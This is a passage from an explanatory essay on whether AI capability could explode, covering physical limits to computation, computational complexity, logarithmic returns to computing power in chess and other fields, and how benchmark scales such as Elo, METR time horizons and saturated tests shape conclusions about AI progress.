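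This is good evidence that the models aren't close to one particular ideal mixture. It is weaker evidence about Solomonoff induction, which includes vastly more programs and could give the counting method a much smaller weight. The researchers also counted only the probability that a model assigned to the three digits. One model assigned up to 83 per cent of its probability to something else, perhaps because a bare string of digits is an odd prompt for a language model.

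The test also didn't measure whether any of these models could improve a successor. Zenil and colleagues argue that self-improvement requires a system to propose explanations or designs and test them against something it doesn't control. They don't claim that self-improvement is impossible, and they think some of the newest systems, including Fable and Astra, already combine language models with methods of this kind. Their main argument is therefore against an explosion driven by imitation alone.

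### What the bound forbids

Suppose someone chooses a 100-bit password by flipping coins and asks a sealed program to guess it. The program can list every possible password, but it can't identify the right one, and neither can any of its successors. The same is true of any fact about the world that doesn't follow from what the first program contained, such as how a patient will respond to a new drug if the program's data doesn't determine the response.

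The bound doesn't prevent a sealed program from finding faster algorithms, proving theorems or learning to play Go. It might not prevent much AI research either. If P1 includes ten trillion tokens of text, the result of any training run on that text is a consequence of P1, however long the run takes. A machine could try millions of designs and keep the best without any input from outside. It would need input to learn how a new chip behaves or what its users want, but a real AI company has plenty of chips and users to learn from.

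Mahoney's bound limits K to logarithmic growth in the number of generations. It would show that capability also grows slowly only if each gain in capability required a corresponding gain in K, and the Go example suggests that it doesn't. Yudkowsky does accept that a mind without senses has a mathematical ceiling, which he puts at about the level of the largest civilisation that a short program could simulate with unlimited memory.

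## What ceilings do physics and computational complexity set?

Yudkowsky's mathematical ceiling assumes unlimited memory, which no real machine has. The laws of physics limit how much information a given amount of matter can hold, how fast it can process that information, and how little energy the processing can use. Mathematics sets further limits, because some problems have no general method for solving them and others need more steps than any computer could take.

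### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

k_B T ln 2

joules of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23. At room temperature this comes to about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), explains the reason. Physical laws never destroy information, so a bit that leaves a computer's memory has to go somewhere. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, it heats them.

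The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) cites estimates that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 to 10^16 arithmetic operations a second. If we roughly guess that an ordinary circuit erases 1,000 bits per arithmetic operation, 20 watts could power 7 × 10^18 operations a second, or 700 to 7,000 times the brain's estimated rate.

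Computer chips have more room for improvement. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 low-precision operations a second on 700 watts. On the same guess, Landauer's limit would allow about 240,000 times as many for that power. According to Walsh, the number of computations per joule has doubled every 19 months since the 1950s. At that pace, chips would reach the limit in about 28 years. It is the only fundamental physical limit that engineers could conceivably reach within a working lifetime.

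Cooling the computer doesn't help much. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so a machine at 3 kelvins could erase one with a hundredth of the energy needed at room temperature. But on Earth, even an ideal refrigerator would use as much energy as the machine saved.

### What reversible computing would change

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. The AND operation, for example, returns 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and otherwise returns 0. Three different pairs of inputs give 0, so the inputs can't be recovered from that result. The NOT operation, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses no information, so there is no minimum amount of energy it must use.

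In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation using only reversible operations. To perform AND reversibly, it can use a third bit that starts at 0 and flip it only if the first two bits are both 1. The third bit then holds the answer, and the two inputs are unchanged. The leftover bits take up memory, but the computer can copy the final answer and then run the calculation backwards to clear them, which roughly doubles the number of steps.

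Even a reversible computer has to correct its errors, and Lloyd points out that this means erasing information. If one elementary operation in a million goes wrong, and each correction erases one bit, then 20 watts could support about 7 × 10^27 operations a second at room temperature, a million times as many as if every operation erased a bit. Reversible computing would therefore replace the limit on operations per second with a limit on errors corrected per second. Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste considerably less energy than conventional ones, but no major AI chip works this way.

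### The most that a kilogram could compute

Energy also limits speed. According to quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E seconds to change from one distinguishable state to another, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^−34 joule seconds. A computer can therefore perform at most

2E/πħ

elementary operations a second. If it could use all the energy in one kilogram of matter, mc², it would reach 5.4 × 10^50. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't change the total, because each one then gets less energy and runs more slowly.

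Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in the 1960s, mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second for one kilogram. Lloyd's figure is four times as high. Lloyd notes that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the energy-time uncertainty relation, so Lloyd's limit is better justified.

Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on memory. A system with energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

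2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Only a black hole reaches the bound, and Lloyd's more direct estimate for a litre is 2 × 10^31. By the estimate of Zheng and Meister, the brain's connections could store about 5 × 10^14.

Nobody could build Lloyd's ultimate computer in practice. Its memory would be a plasma at about a billion degrees, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Correcting its errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun produces, even if fewer than one in every ten billion operations went wrong. Lloyd therefore also considers ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus.

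| System | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Human brain (estimate cited by Hutter) | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| Nvidia H100 chip | about 10^15 |
| 20-watt computer at Landauer's limit | about 7 × 10^18 |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter | about 10^40 |
| One kilogram of matter, using all its energy | 5.4 × 10^50 |

The first three rows count arithmetic operations and the last two count simpler ones, so the comparison is uncertain by a factor of perhaps 1,000. This hardly matters when the gap is a factor of 10^25. But heat would stop engineers long before they reached 10^40 operations per second. If one operation in a million erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off about 3 × 10^13 watts, more than all of humanity uses.

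### Why exponential growth has to end

Hutter distinguishes two ways for computing to grow. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter turns into better and better computers, until it reaches the best possible arrangement. In an outward explosion, computers of fixed quality spread through more and more matter. Nothing can travel faster than light, so after t years of expansion the computers occupy at most a sphere with a radius of t light years. Its volume is

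(4/3)πt³

cubic light years. If matter is spread evenly, resources can grow no faster than the cube of time.

The growth equation dA/dt = kA^r gives cubic growth when r = 2/3. This growth never stops, but its annual rate after t years is 3/t. The rate falls from 3 per cent after a century to 0.3 per cent after a millennium, so any exponential eventually overtakes cubic growth.

How soon exponentially growing energy use would reach the limits of sunlight depends mostly on its doubling time. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, while about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth and the Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts in total. The table gives the time needed to reach each of the two larger figures.

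| Energy use doubles every | Sunlight reaching the Earth | Whole output of the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13 years | 44 years |
| 2 years | 26 years | 88 years |
| 30 years | 390 years | 1,320 years |

After that, growth would need other stars. The Sun's neighbourhood has about 0.004 stars per cubic light year, so an expansion at the speed of light would reach about 17 stars in ten years and 17,000 in a hundred. If energy use doubled every year, it would equal the output of a thousand Suns after ten years, so the expansion could never keep up. If it doubled every 30 years, the expansion could keep up for about 670 years, counting every star as equal to the Sun. Exponential growth in energy use would therefore end within about half a century if it doubled every year, and within about 2,000 years if it doubled every 30.

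Computing could grow for longer than energy use, because engineers could get more operations from each joule. In 2004 the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated a limit that allows for such efficiency gains. The accelerating expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy. They concluded that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, can't continue for more than about 600 years.

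Current growth rates will meet economic limits much sooner. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. If AI now used 20 gigawatts and its power use grew at that rate, it would match humanity's present energy use in under eight years. They also estimate that better hardware adds a factor of 1.5 a year and better algorithms a factor of 3, and those gains could continue after spending levelled off.

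### Faster or more intelligent?

In the mailing-list post *Limiting factor to the Intelligence Singularity?*, Resch (2023) argues that limits on computing also limit intelligence, because intelligence depends on computation and memory. That follows, but it doesn't mean that intelligence rises whenever computing power does. Hutter separates a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion.

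He imagines a society of software people who live in a virtual world. If engineers speed up the people and their surroundings equally, the only change the people notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. Outsiders see them live through more history in an hour, but nobody has become more intelligent.

The result is different if only the people or only their surroundings speed up. People who think faster than their surroundings change have more time to reason about each event but receive less new information per hour of thought. If the surroundings speed up instead, people know more when they make each decision but have less time to consider it. Hutter expects both benefits to reach a limit, because people can work out only so much from limited information, and a limited mind can use only so much information. The engineers could also use the extra computing to add more people. A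 larger society might invent more, but Hutter sees no clear relation between the number of people making a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

Walsh argues that speed alone does not produce intelligence, since a dog is unlikely to play chess however fast it thinks. The example works because the dog has no method that more time would improve. Many programs do have such a method, including AlphaZero, whose search finds better moves when it can examine more positions. Hutter accepts that such programs make it hard to draw a clear line between speed and intelligence.

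The distinction also matters less to Good's argument than it appears to. Making a competent AI researcher a thousand times faster would produce discoveries sooner, even if its ideas were no better. In the growth equation, this would raise k without changing r, though waiting for experiments would reduce the gain.

### An upper bound of one

Shane Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

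Υ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ)

where the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate, K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and V(μ) is the reward that the agent can expect there. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The score lies between 0 and 1, and a theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest score possible. AIXI plans using Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out exactly, so real machines can only approach its score.

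Hutter writes that, at face value, this bound would make an intelligence explosion impossible, but that measuring intelligence on a different scale might allow one. If the whole world were a game of chess, a program's intelligence I might rise towards 1, the score of perfect play. On the scale 1/(1 − I), a rise from 0.99 to 0.999 becomes a rise from 100 to 1,000, and intelligence goes to infinity as play approaches perfection. Hutter finds the original scale more natural for chess, but suggests that in a society of machines close to AIXI, a tiny difference in score might decide which of them survived.

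The bound comes from how Legg and Hutter constructed the scale. A weighted average of rewards that can't exceed 1 always has a maximum, no matter how much more a system near the top could do in the world than one lower down. People's position on the scale matters more, but nobody has measured it. Hutter doubts that people are already close to optimal at achieving their goals, but says he can't rule it out.

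AIXI is also not the best agent at every task. Genewein and colleagues explain that it maximises average performance over all environments, so a specialised program may beat it on a particular set of tests. An AI company could therefore make its system much better at medicine and programming while hardly changing the system's Υ.

### Problems that intelligence can't overcome

Some problems can't be solved by any general method. The best-known is the halting problem, which is determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could always answer correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H would be wrong about D, so no such H can exist.

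This means a self-improving machine can't have a test that determines, for every possible successor, whether that successor will ever finish a task. However, it can choose its successors from among the programs it can check. Human programmers also lack such a test, and they still write programs that reliably stop.

Other problems are solvable in principle but take too long. Suppose the best method for a problem needs 2^n steps for n items. A computer that is a thousand times faster can handle only ten more items in the same time. In a year, an H100 could solve the problem for about 74 items, and Lloyd's one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" for about 193. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* extends his method to the whole universe. With a mass of roughly 10^53 kilograms and an age of 14 billion years, the universe could have performed about 10^121 operations so far, enough for about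 400 items.

For many important problems, nobody has proved that such slow methods are unavoidable. These include the hardest problems in the class NP, whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method for finding the solutions exists, but this question, known as whether P equals NP, is unsolved. A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, implies that one standard problem in this class needs exponentially many steps. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of it. Even a correct refutation wouldn't show that P equals NP, but it would show that this problem can be solved faster than many researchers had assumed.

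Like chess endgames, some whole games have a ceiling set by perfect play. Tic-tac-toe has strategies that never lose, and Yampolskiy gives the example of checkers, which researchers have solved completely. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but nobody can calculate it yet. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect Go player. Chess has around 10^44 or 10^45 legal positions and Go about 2 × 10^170, so even a computer that had used the whole universe since the beginning of time could not have examined every Go position.

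Chaotic systems limit prediction in another way, because small errors in measuring them grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Halving the initial error then extends the useful forecast by two days, and making the measurements a million times more accurate extends it by only about 40 days. A more intelligent forecaster could make better use of the measurements, but couldn't recover details that nobody had measured.

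### Do hard problems keep machines weak?

Walsh uses results like these to argue against the idea of runaway growth. He argues that even exponential improvement in computers cannot keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster. He accepts that computational complexity is largely about the worst case, and that AI programs often use heuristics, methods that usually work well but have no guarantee. But heuristics have limits too, and he expects some problems to be too hard for even a superhuman machine to solve approximately.

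The travelling salesman problem shows that a problem can be hard in the worst case but manageable in practice. The goal is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. If the distances can be any numbers, no fast algorithm can guarantee a route within any fixed multiple of the shortest, unless P equals NP. But real distances are easier to handle. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, reports an exact solution for 85,900 cities and a route through 1,904,711 cities within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length.

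Gwern argues that inferring limits on machine intelligence from the hardness of computational problems requires several doubtful assumptions. A machine may be able to accept an approximate answer, use a method that works well on typical cases, or change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot with poor vision can follow lines painted on the floor. Gwern also quotes a remark attributed to John von Neumann, that people will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Someone who can keep a balanced stick upright doesn't need to predict which way it would fall.

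Complexity theory also ignores constant factors. The running times of two programs can grow at the same exponential rate while one program is a million times faster, and the faster one will solve somewhat larger problems. Gwern argues that a small advantage like this can have large consequences when it recurs. In one of the essay's examples, a chess program beats the world champion in 94 per cent of games. If there are no draws, it wins 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

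This is a good reply to anyone who thinks complexity will keep machines close to human level. It is a weaker defence of an intelligence explosion, because winning matches doesn't make a machine better at designing machines. Whether its victories lead to further improvement depends on what it gains from them, such as money for more computers.

The writer Ramez Naam applied the complexity argument to AI design. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only an AI 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Gwern objects that the AI could at least copy itself.

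Naam's arithmetic also seems wrong on his own assumption. If the team has an intelligence of 1 and built a mind of 2, it solved a problem of difficulty 4. An AI with twice the team's ability could solve a problem of difficulty 8 in the same time, and build a mind of about 2.8. Each later gain would be smaller, and intelligence would approach 4. But this ceiling exists only if every round gets the same time and computing power, another assumption Gwern rejects. If each round used twice as much computing power as the last, this model would have no ceiling.

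### Which ceilings could matter soon?

Ord's list of ceilings helps separate limits that nothing can lift from limits of a particular technology. The last two columns of the table apply his categories to the limits described above.

| Ceiling on | What could raise it | Relevance in the coming decades |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Nothing | Already binding on some tasks, such as solved games |
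| Intelligence from given resources | More energy and matter | Energy supply on Earth matters, but the ultimate limits don't |
| A hardware design, such as silicon chips | A different kind of computer | Probably high |
| An algorithm design, such as neural networks | A different kind of algorithm | Unknown |
| What training data can teach | New observations and experiments | High in fields with little data |

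The second row is the hardest to quantify. Landauer's formula limits how many bits a machine can erase per joule, but not how much intelligence it can get from each erasure. A LessWrong post, *Bits per Joule*, proposes measuring how many bits a system adds to its model of its environment per joule, and how much control over that environment it gains. This measure would allow comparisons between brains and computers, but it would not by itself show how efficient the best possible system could be.

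Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that many fundamental limits, such as the speed of light and the halting problem, are well understood. But we can't infer from these limits whether a superintelligent machine could cure ageing or simulate a human brain.

In the near term, the time needed to run experiments and replace hardware may constrain growth more than any ultimate limit. Genewein and colleagues observe that some experiments can't run faster than the real-world processes they study, such as those involving living organisms or whole economies that nobody can simulate accurately enough. Ord mentions that designing a successor to the current method of printing the finest chips could take decades, whereas improving how a model trains takes months. AI systems that quickly found the best algorithms for existing chips would then level off, perhaps for years, until people or machines had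 built a new kind of factory.

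## Does capability grow only with the logarithm of resources?

Self-improving machines might progress slowly even if they never had to wait for factories or experiments, because each gain in ability might take several times as much computing as the last. Capability would then rise only with the logarithm of resources, so exponential growth in computing would produce only linear progress. Computer chess has one of the longest records of progress that looks like this.

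### A straight line in chess

In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten used the record of chess programs to question the intelligence explosion, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Elo ratings predict how well one chess player will score against another. The ratings of the best programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of algorithms had both grown exponentially.

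Felten asked what would follow if designing machines were like playing chess. A machine's performance as a designer would rise only with the logarithm of its intelligence, I, so

dI/dt = log I

and after a long time T, intelligence would be roughly proportional to T log T. Suppose I starts at 2.7, where its natural logarithm is 1. It reaches 1,000 after about 176 units of time. A machine that kept improving at its initial speed would have reached only about 178 by then, but one whose speed rose in proportion to its intelligence would have passed 1,000 after 16 units. Felten's machine does speed up, though far less than Good expected.

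Having studied computational complexity, Felten found it very plausible that machine design works this way, though he didn't claim to know it. He thought that people who expect an explosion should have to explain why machine design doesn't work this way. That is a fair reply to Good's "unquestionably". But a chess program doesn't design chess programs, so its rating can't show how the ability to design machines depends on intelligence.

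### Five fields that needed exponentially more computing

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) looked for the same pattern in chess and four other fields, using records that end between 2017 and 2021.

| Field | Gain from ten times as much computing | Variance explained by computing | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
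| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% | 22 |
| Predicting how proteins fold | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Finding oil (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

In some of these fields, it is easy to see why progress takes so much computing. If chess players have ten possible moves each turn, a program that searches four moves ahead has to examine 10,000 positions, and one that searches six ahead, a million. A weather model divides the atmosphere into blocks, and halving each block's length, width and height takes eight times as much computing.

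The percentages probably exaggerate the role of computing, because programs improved over the same years as computers got faster. According to a study that Thompson and colleagues mention, a modern chess program running on a 1994 personal computer would have played at world champion Garry Kasparov's level several years before IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue did, so better algorithms must have mattered a great deal. The estimated gain from computing itself is more reliable, because Deep Blue's designers had expected about 200 points from a tenfold increase in speed, and weather forecasters routinely test whether a longer calculation gives a better forecast.

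The figures for proteins and oil are much less reliable. Only five of about 200 papers on protein folding gave usable information about computing. For oil, Thompson and colleagues had hoped to study four companies but found good enough data only for BP. They also estimated that, for a given amount of computing, BP's success rate fell by 14 percentage points a year as the easy sites ran out. Over 21 years in which BP's computing grew 200,000-fold, these figures imply a gain of 228 points from computing and a loss of 294 from the dwindling supply of easy sites, so a small error in either would make a large difference.

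None of these straight lines can continue forever. The average error in three-day forecasts was 3.0°F in 2017. If every tenfold increase in computing removed another third of a degree, nine more increases would make the forecasts perfect, which is impossible because the weather is chaotic. A logarithm may therefore fit the data we have even if the underlying relationship is not logarithmic.

### "The log of the resources"

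In February 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, applied the idea to AI in general. He wrote in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By resources he mainly meant data and computing power.

Altman didn't think this was a reason to stop investing. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he says the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. If so, the intelligence that a fixed budget buys rises by the same amount each year. In a passage on the website AI for Less Suffering, he also claims that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". OpenAI depends on investors who believe this claim, which nobody can test without a measure of intelligence.

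Defenders of the logarithmic view find such a measure in tests. As AI improves, its success rate on a particular kind of task usually rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. These S-shaped curves are symmetrical and have broadly similar widths when plotted against the logarithm of computing power, but are lopsided and differ enormously in width when plotted against computing power itself. Psychologists see similar S-curves when they plot people's chances of answering a test question correctly against their IQ, so IQ may also be a logarithmic scale. Some defenders guess that 50 IQ points correspond to a tenfold increase in computing power, after adjusting for better algorithms. Raising an AI's IQ from 100 to 1,000 would then take 10^18 times as much computing power.

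Critics reply that the shape of the curves depends partly on how the tests are designed. Test designers don't release tests that current systems already pass, and they mix easy and hard questions so that a test stays useful for a while. The curves might therefore look much the same however fast AI improved. The IQ estimate also extrapolates far beyond the scores of anyone who has taken an IQ test, and its defenders accept that it could be wrong by a factor of two even within the human range.

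Ord is also struck by how much computing each improvement takes. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought published, he discusses a chart that OpenAI released with its reasoning model o1. The model's accuracy on competition mathematics rose linearly with the logarithm of the computing used, so equal gains took exponentially more computing. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much computing as its predecessor. Ord notes that computer scientists usually take such steep increases as a sign of brute force.

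The relation isn't always logarithmic. Ord cites a 2020 power law for a model's errors in predicting text. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, which makes it grow as the twentieth root of computing. Three successive tenfold increases in computing then add about 12, 14 and 15 per cent of the original accuracy. A logarithm would add the same amount each time, and with noisy data it would be hard to tell the two apart. Over a long enough range they differ greatly. Each doubling of accuracy takes about a million times as much computing under the power law, while under the logarithm that factor grows with each doubling.

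Ord still thinks progress over time has been impressive, because resources have grown quickly. He uses estimates that the computing used for training has grown about fourfold a year, while better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result each year to about a third of what it was the year before. He objects that better algorithms don't change the shape of the curve. But under a logarithmic law, cutting the required computing to a third every year adds the same amount of capability every year with no extra hardware, for as long as researchers can keep making such cuts.

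### Is progress becoming more expensive?

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord predicts that adding computing power will soon be perhaps half as important to AI progress as it has been since 2020. He expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027. He accepts that a new way of using computing power might take over whenever an old one runs out. The long-term trend would then be many S-curves stacked on one another, as he thinks it was for Moore's law.

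Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that developers must increase reinforcement learning 10,000-fold to get the gain they would get from using 100 times as much computing when the model answers questions. *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, replies that the returns may be higher, since the estimate rests mainly on the slopes of two lines in OpenAI's o1 chart. Epoch AI also reports that the cost of running models at a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, but warns that the true fall may be slower because benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models that have learned from larger ones.

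Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* raises the same concern about AI agents, which can now do much longer tasks than they could a few years ago. If the cost of a task rises faster than its length, agents could become more capable but less competitive with people. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes this. It compared the cost of using each leading model with the cost of paying a person to do the same work, and found that the ratio had not risen from one model to the next. When it capped agents' spending at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task they could do still doubled about every three months.

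Ord has described his own evidence on this as weak, so Redwood Research has the stronger argument for now. But its figures cover only the cost of running models, so they don't show whether developers have to spend exponentially more on training to keep the trend going.

### What an Elo rating measures

Whether chess shows diminishing returns at all depends partly on the rating system. If player A's Elo rating is d points higher than player B's, A's expected score is

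1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 per cent. A lead of 400 gives 91 per cent, or odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 gives odds of 100 to 1. Ord points out that the rating is really the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds between them. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in strength.

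In Thompson and colleagues' data, ten times as much computing adds 242 points, which multiplies a program's strength by about 4. Strength therefore grows roughly as the 0.6th power of computing. Returns still diminish on this scale, but much less than they would if strength grew logarithmically. Programs gained 37.6 points a year on average, so their strength doubled about every 3.2 years.

Felten answered this objection in *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He accepted that exponentiating the ratings would produce a scale, which he called ExpElo, that makes exactly the same predictions. But he considered Elo the natural measure because chess officials had chosen it long before this debate and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes each 200 points wide. When a reader objected that chess only ranks players and that any numbers are arbitrary, Felten conceded that this was arguably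 right for chess.

The officials' choice shows that Elo is convenient for classifying people, not that it belongs in an equation for self-improvement, where the choice of scale completely changes the answer. Let E stand for log I. Felten assumes that a designer's performance, E, determines how fast I rises, and finds that I grows only slightly faster than linearly. Suppose instead that E determines how fast E itself rises, so that better designers add more rating points per year. E then grows exponentially, and I grows as the exponential of an exponential. We can't use the chess ratings to decide which assumption is right, because they measure how well the programs played, not their designers' skill.

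### Fifteen points a year or a doubling every four months?

Two widely used measures of current AI raise the same problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate.

| Model | Released | Epoch's index | METR's time horizon |
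|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that Epoch's index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, which looks linear. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, which is exponential. Other estimates from 2026 are a little slower. Anthropic says the horizon has doubled roughly every four months, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that systems complete 80 per cent of the time.

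Linear growth in the index and exponential growth in the horizon can describe the same progress. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points and the horizon doubled about six times, so each doubling corresponds to about 4 points. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every 3.3 months, which is close to what METR found. However, two models are too few to establish the relation.

If the same relation held for GPT-6 Astra, its horizon would be about 64 hours, but METR's current tasks couldn't confirm this. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached "at least 16 hours". Because that result is only a lower bound, it can't show whether the trend has since sped up or slowed down. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which cut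 the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

Ord has suggested a simple model that links the horizon to error rates, in which an agent has a fixed chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a human. An agent that completes 70-minute tasks half the time would then complete one-minute tasks 99 per cent of the time, and halving its failure rate would double both its 50 and 99 per cent horizons. On this model, exponential growth in the horizon corresponds to an exponential fall in the failure rate. Ord now finds it fairly convincing that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. He cites an analysis by Gus Hamilton whose estimate of the 99 per cent horizon differs from METR's by a factor of 20.

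### Which conclusions depend on the scale?

Whether growth appears to speed up or slow down can depend on the scale. Ord gives the example of a score that rises as t^10, which speeds up over time, while its logarithm rises as 10 log t, which slows down. Anyone who argues that capability must grow slowly because it is logarithmic therefore has to justify the choice of scale, and the justification depends on what the argument is about.

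If the question is how valuable AI is, its capability should be measured by the value it adds. In *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten imagines a task in which every right answer has one value and every wrong answer a lower one. AI adds nothing until it makes fewer errors than people, then adds value quickly, and soon has little left to add. Suppose a right answer is worth $1, a wrong one is worth nothing, and people are wrong 5 per cent of the time. An AI that is wrong 0.5 per cent of the time adds 4.5 cents per answer. Reducing its errors another tenfold adds less than half a cent more.

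The same improvement can matter far more when errors accumulate. If a project requires 1,000 correct steps in a row, an AI with an error rate of 0.5 per cent per step completes it less than 1 per cent of the time, while one with an error rate of 0.05 per cent completes it 61 per cent of the time. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* makes a similar point about thresholds. Logarithmic returns might matter much less if a single $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query couldn't.

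Other conclusions don't depend on the scale. A chess program with ten times as much computing would score about 80 per cent against the original version, and one with twice as much would score about 60 per cent. Relabelling the ratings doesn't change these results, which of two systems is better, when one overtook the other, or how much computing it took to get from one to the next. The diminishing returns that Thompson and colleagues found are real in this sense, since beating the latest program by the same margin always takes another tenfold increase in computing.

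If no better system is possible, there is also a ceiling whatever scale is used. Felten estimated the ceiling for chess from a player's error rate. Suppose a player makes a mistake on one move in a hundred, and games last fifty moves. The player then plays about half its games perfectly. It draws those games against a perfect opponent, so it gets at least 25 per cent of the points and can't be more than about 200 Elo points below perfect play. Using research by the computer scientist Ken Regan, Felten put perfect play at around 3600. He put the best established program, Stockfish, at around 3400 and expected ratings to level off within a few years. Thompson and colleagues give the best program a rating of 3547 in July 2021, which is below his estimate, although ratings from different lists aren't strictly comparable.

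A ceiling, however, can be finite on one scale and infinite on another, as with Hutter's two scales for chess. Ord points out that an infinite METR horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable on the kind of tasks METR uses, and it might still be bad at learning new things. But the logarithm of an infinite value is also infinite, so a logarithmic scale alone can't rule out capability becoming infinite on a certain date.

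The important scale for an intelligence explosion is how much a more capable system speeds up AI research. Chess ratings, Epoch's index and METR's horizon don't measure that directly.

### What happens when a test runs out

On some of the hardest tests, AI systems have gone from solving few problems to solving nearly all of them in little more than a year. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in July 2025, when the best system solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported these results and Epoch AI's conclusion that the test was saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best systems.

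Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best of the leading models scored 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with the foundation's standard software. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Much of the rise from 0.5 to 99.9 per cent therefore came from the software around the model.

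A score can rise suddenly even when ability improves steadily. Suppose a system's odds of solving a problem are multiplied by the same factor every month. Its score will take as long to go from 1 to 10 per cent as from 90 to 99, and less than twice as long to go from 10 to 90. Anyone who looks only at the percentages will see a breakthrough followed by a slowdown. The odds, however, will grow exponentially until the system solves every problem, when they become infinite.

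A perfect score also doesn't show how far an ability extends beyond what the test measures. If one system stops improving on the day it reaches 100 per cent and another keeps improving for ten more years, both will score 100 per cent throughout. The score proves that any ceiling on the ability is at least as high as the test required, but the ceiling could be only slightly higher or much higher.

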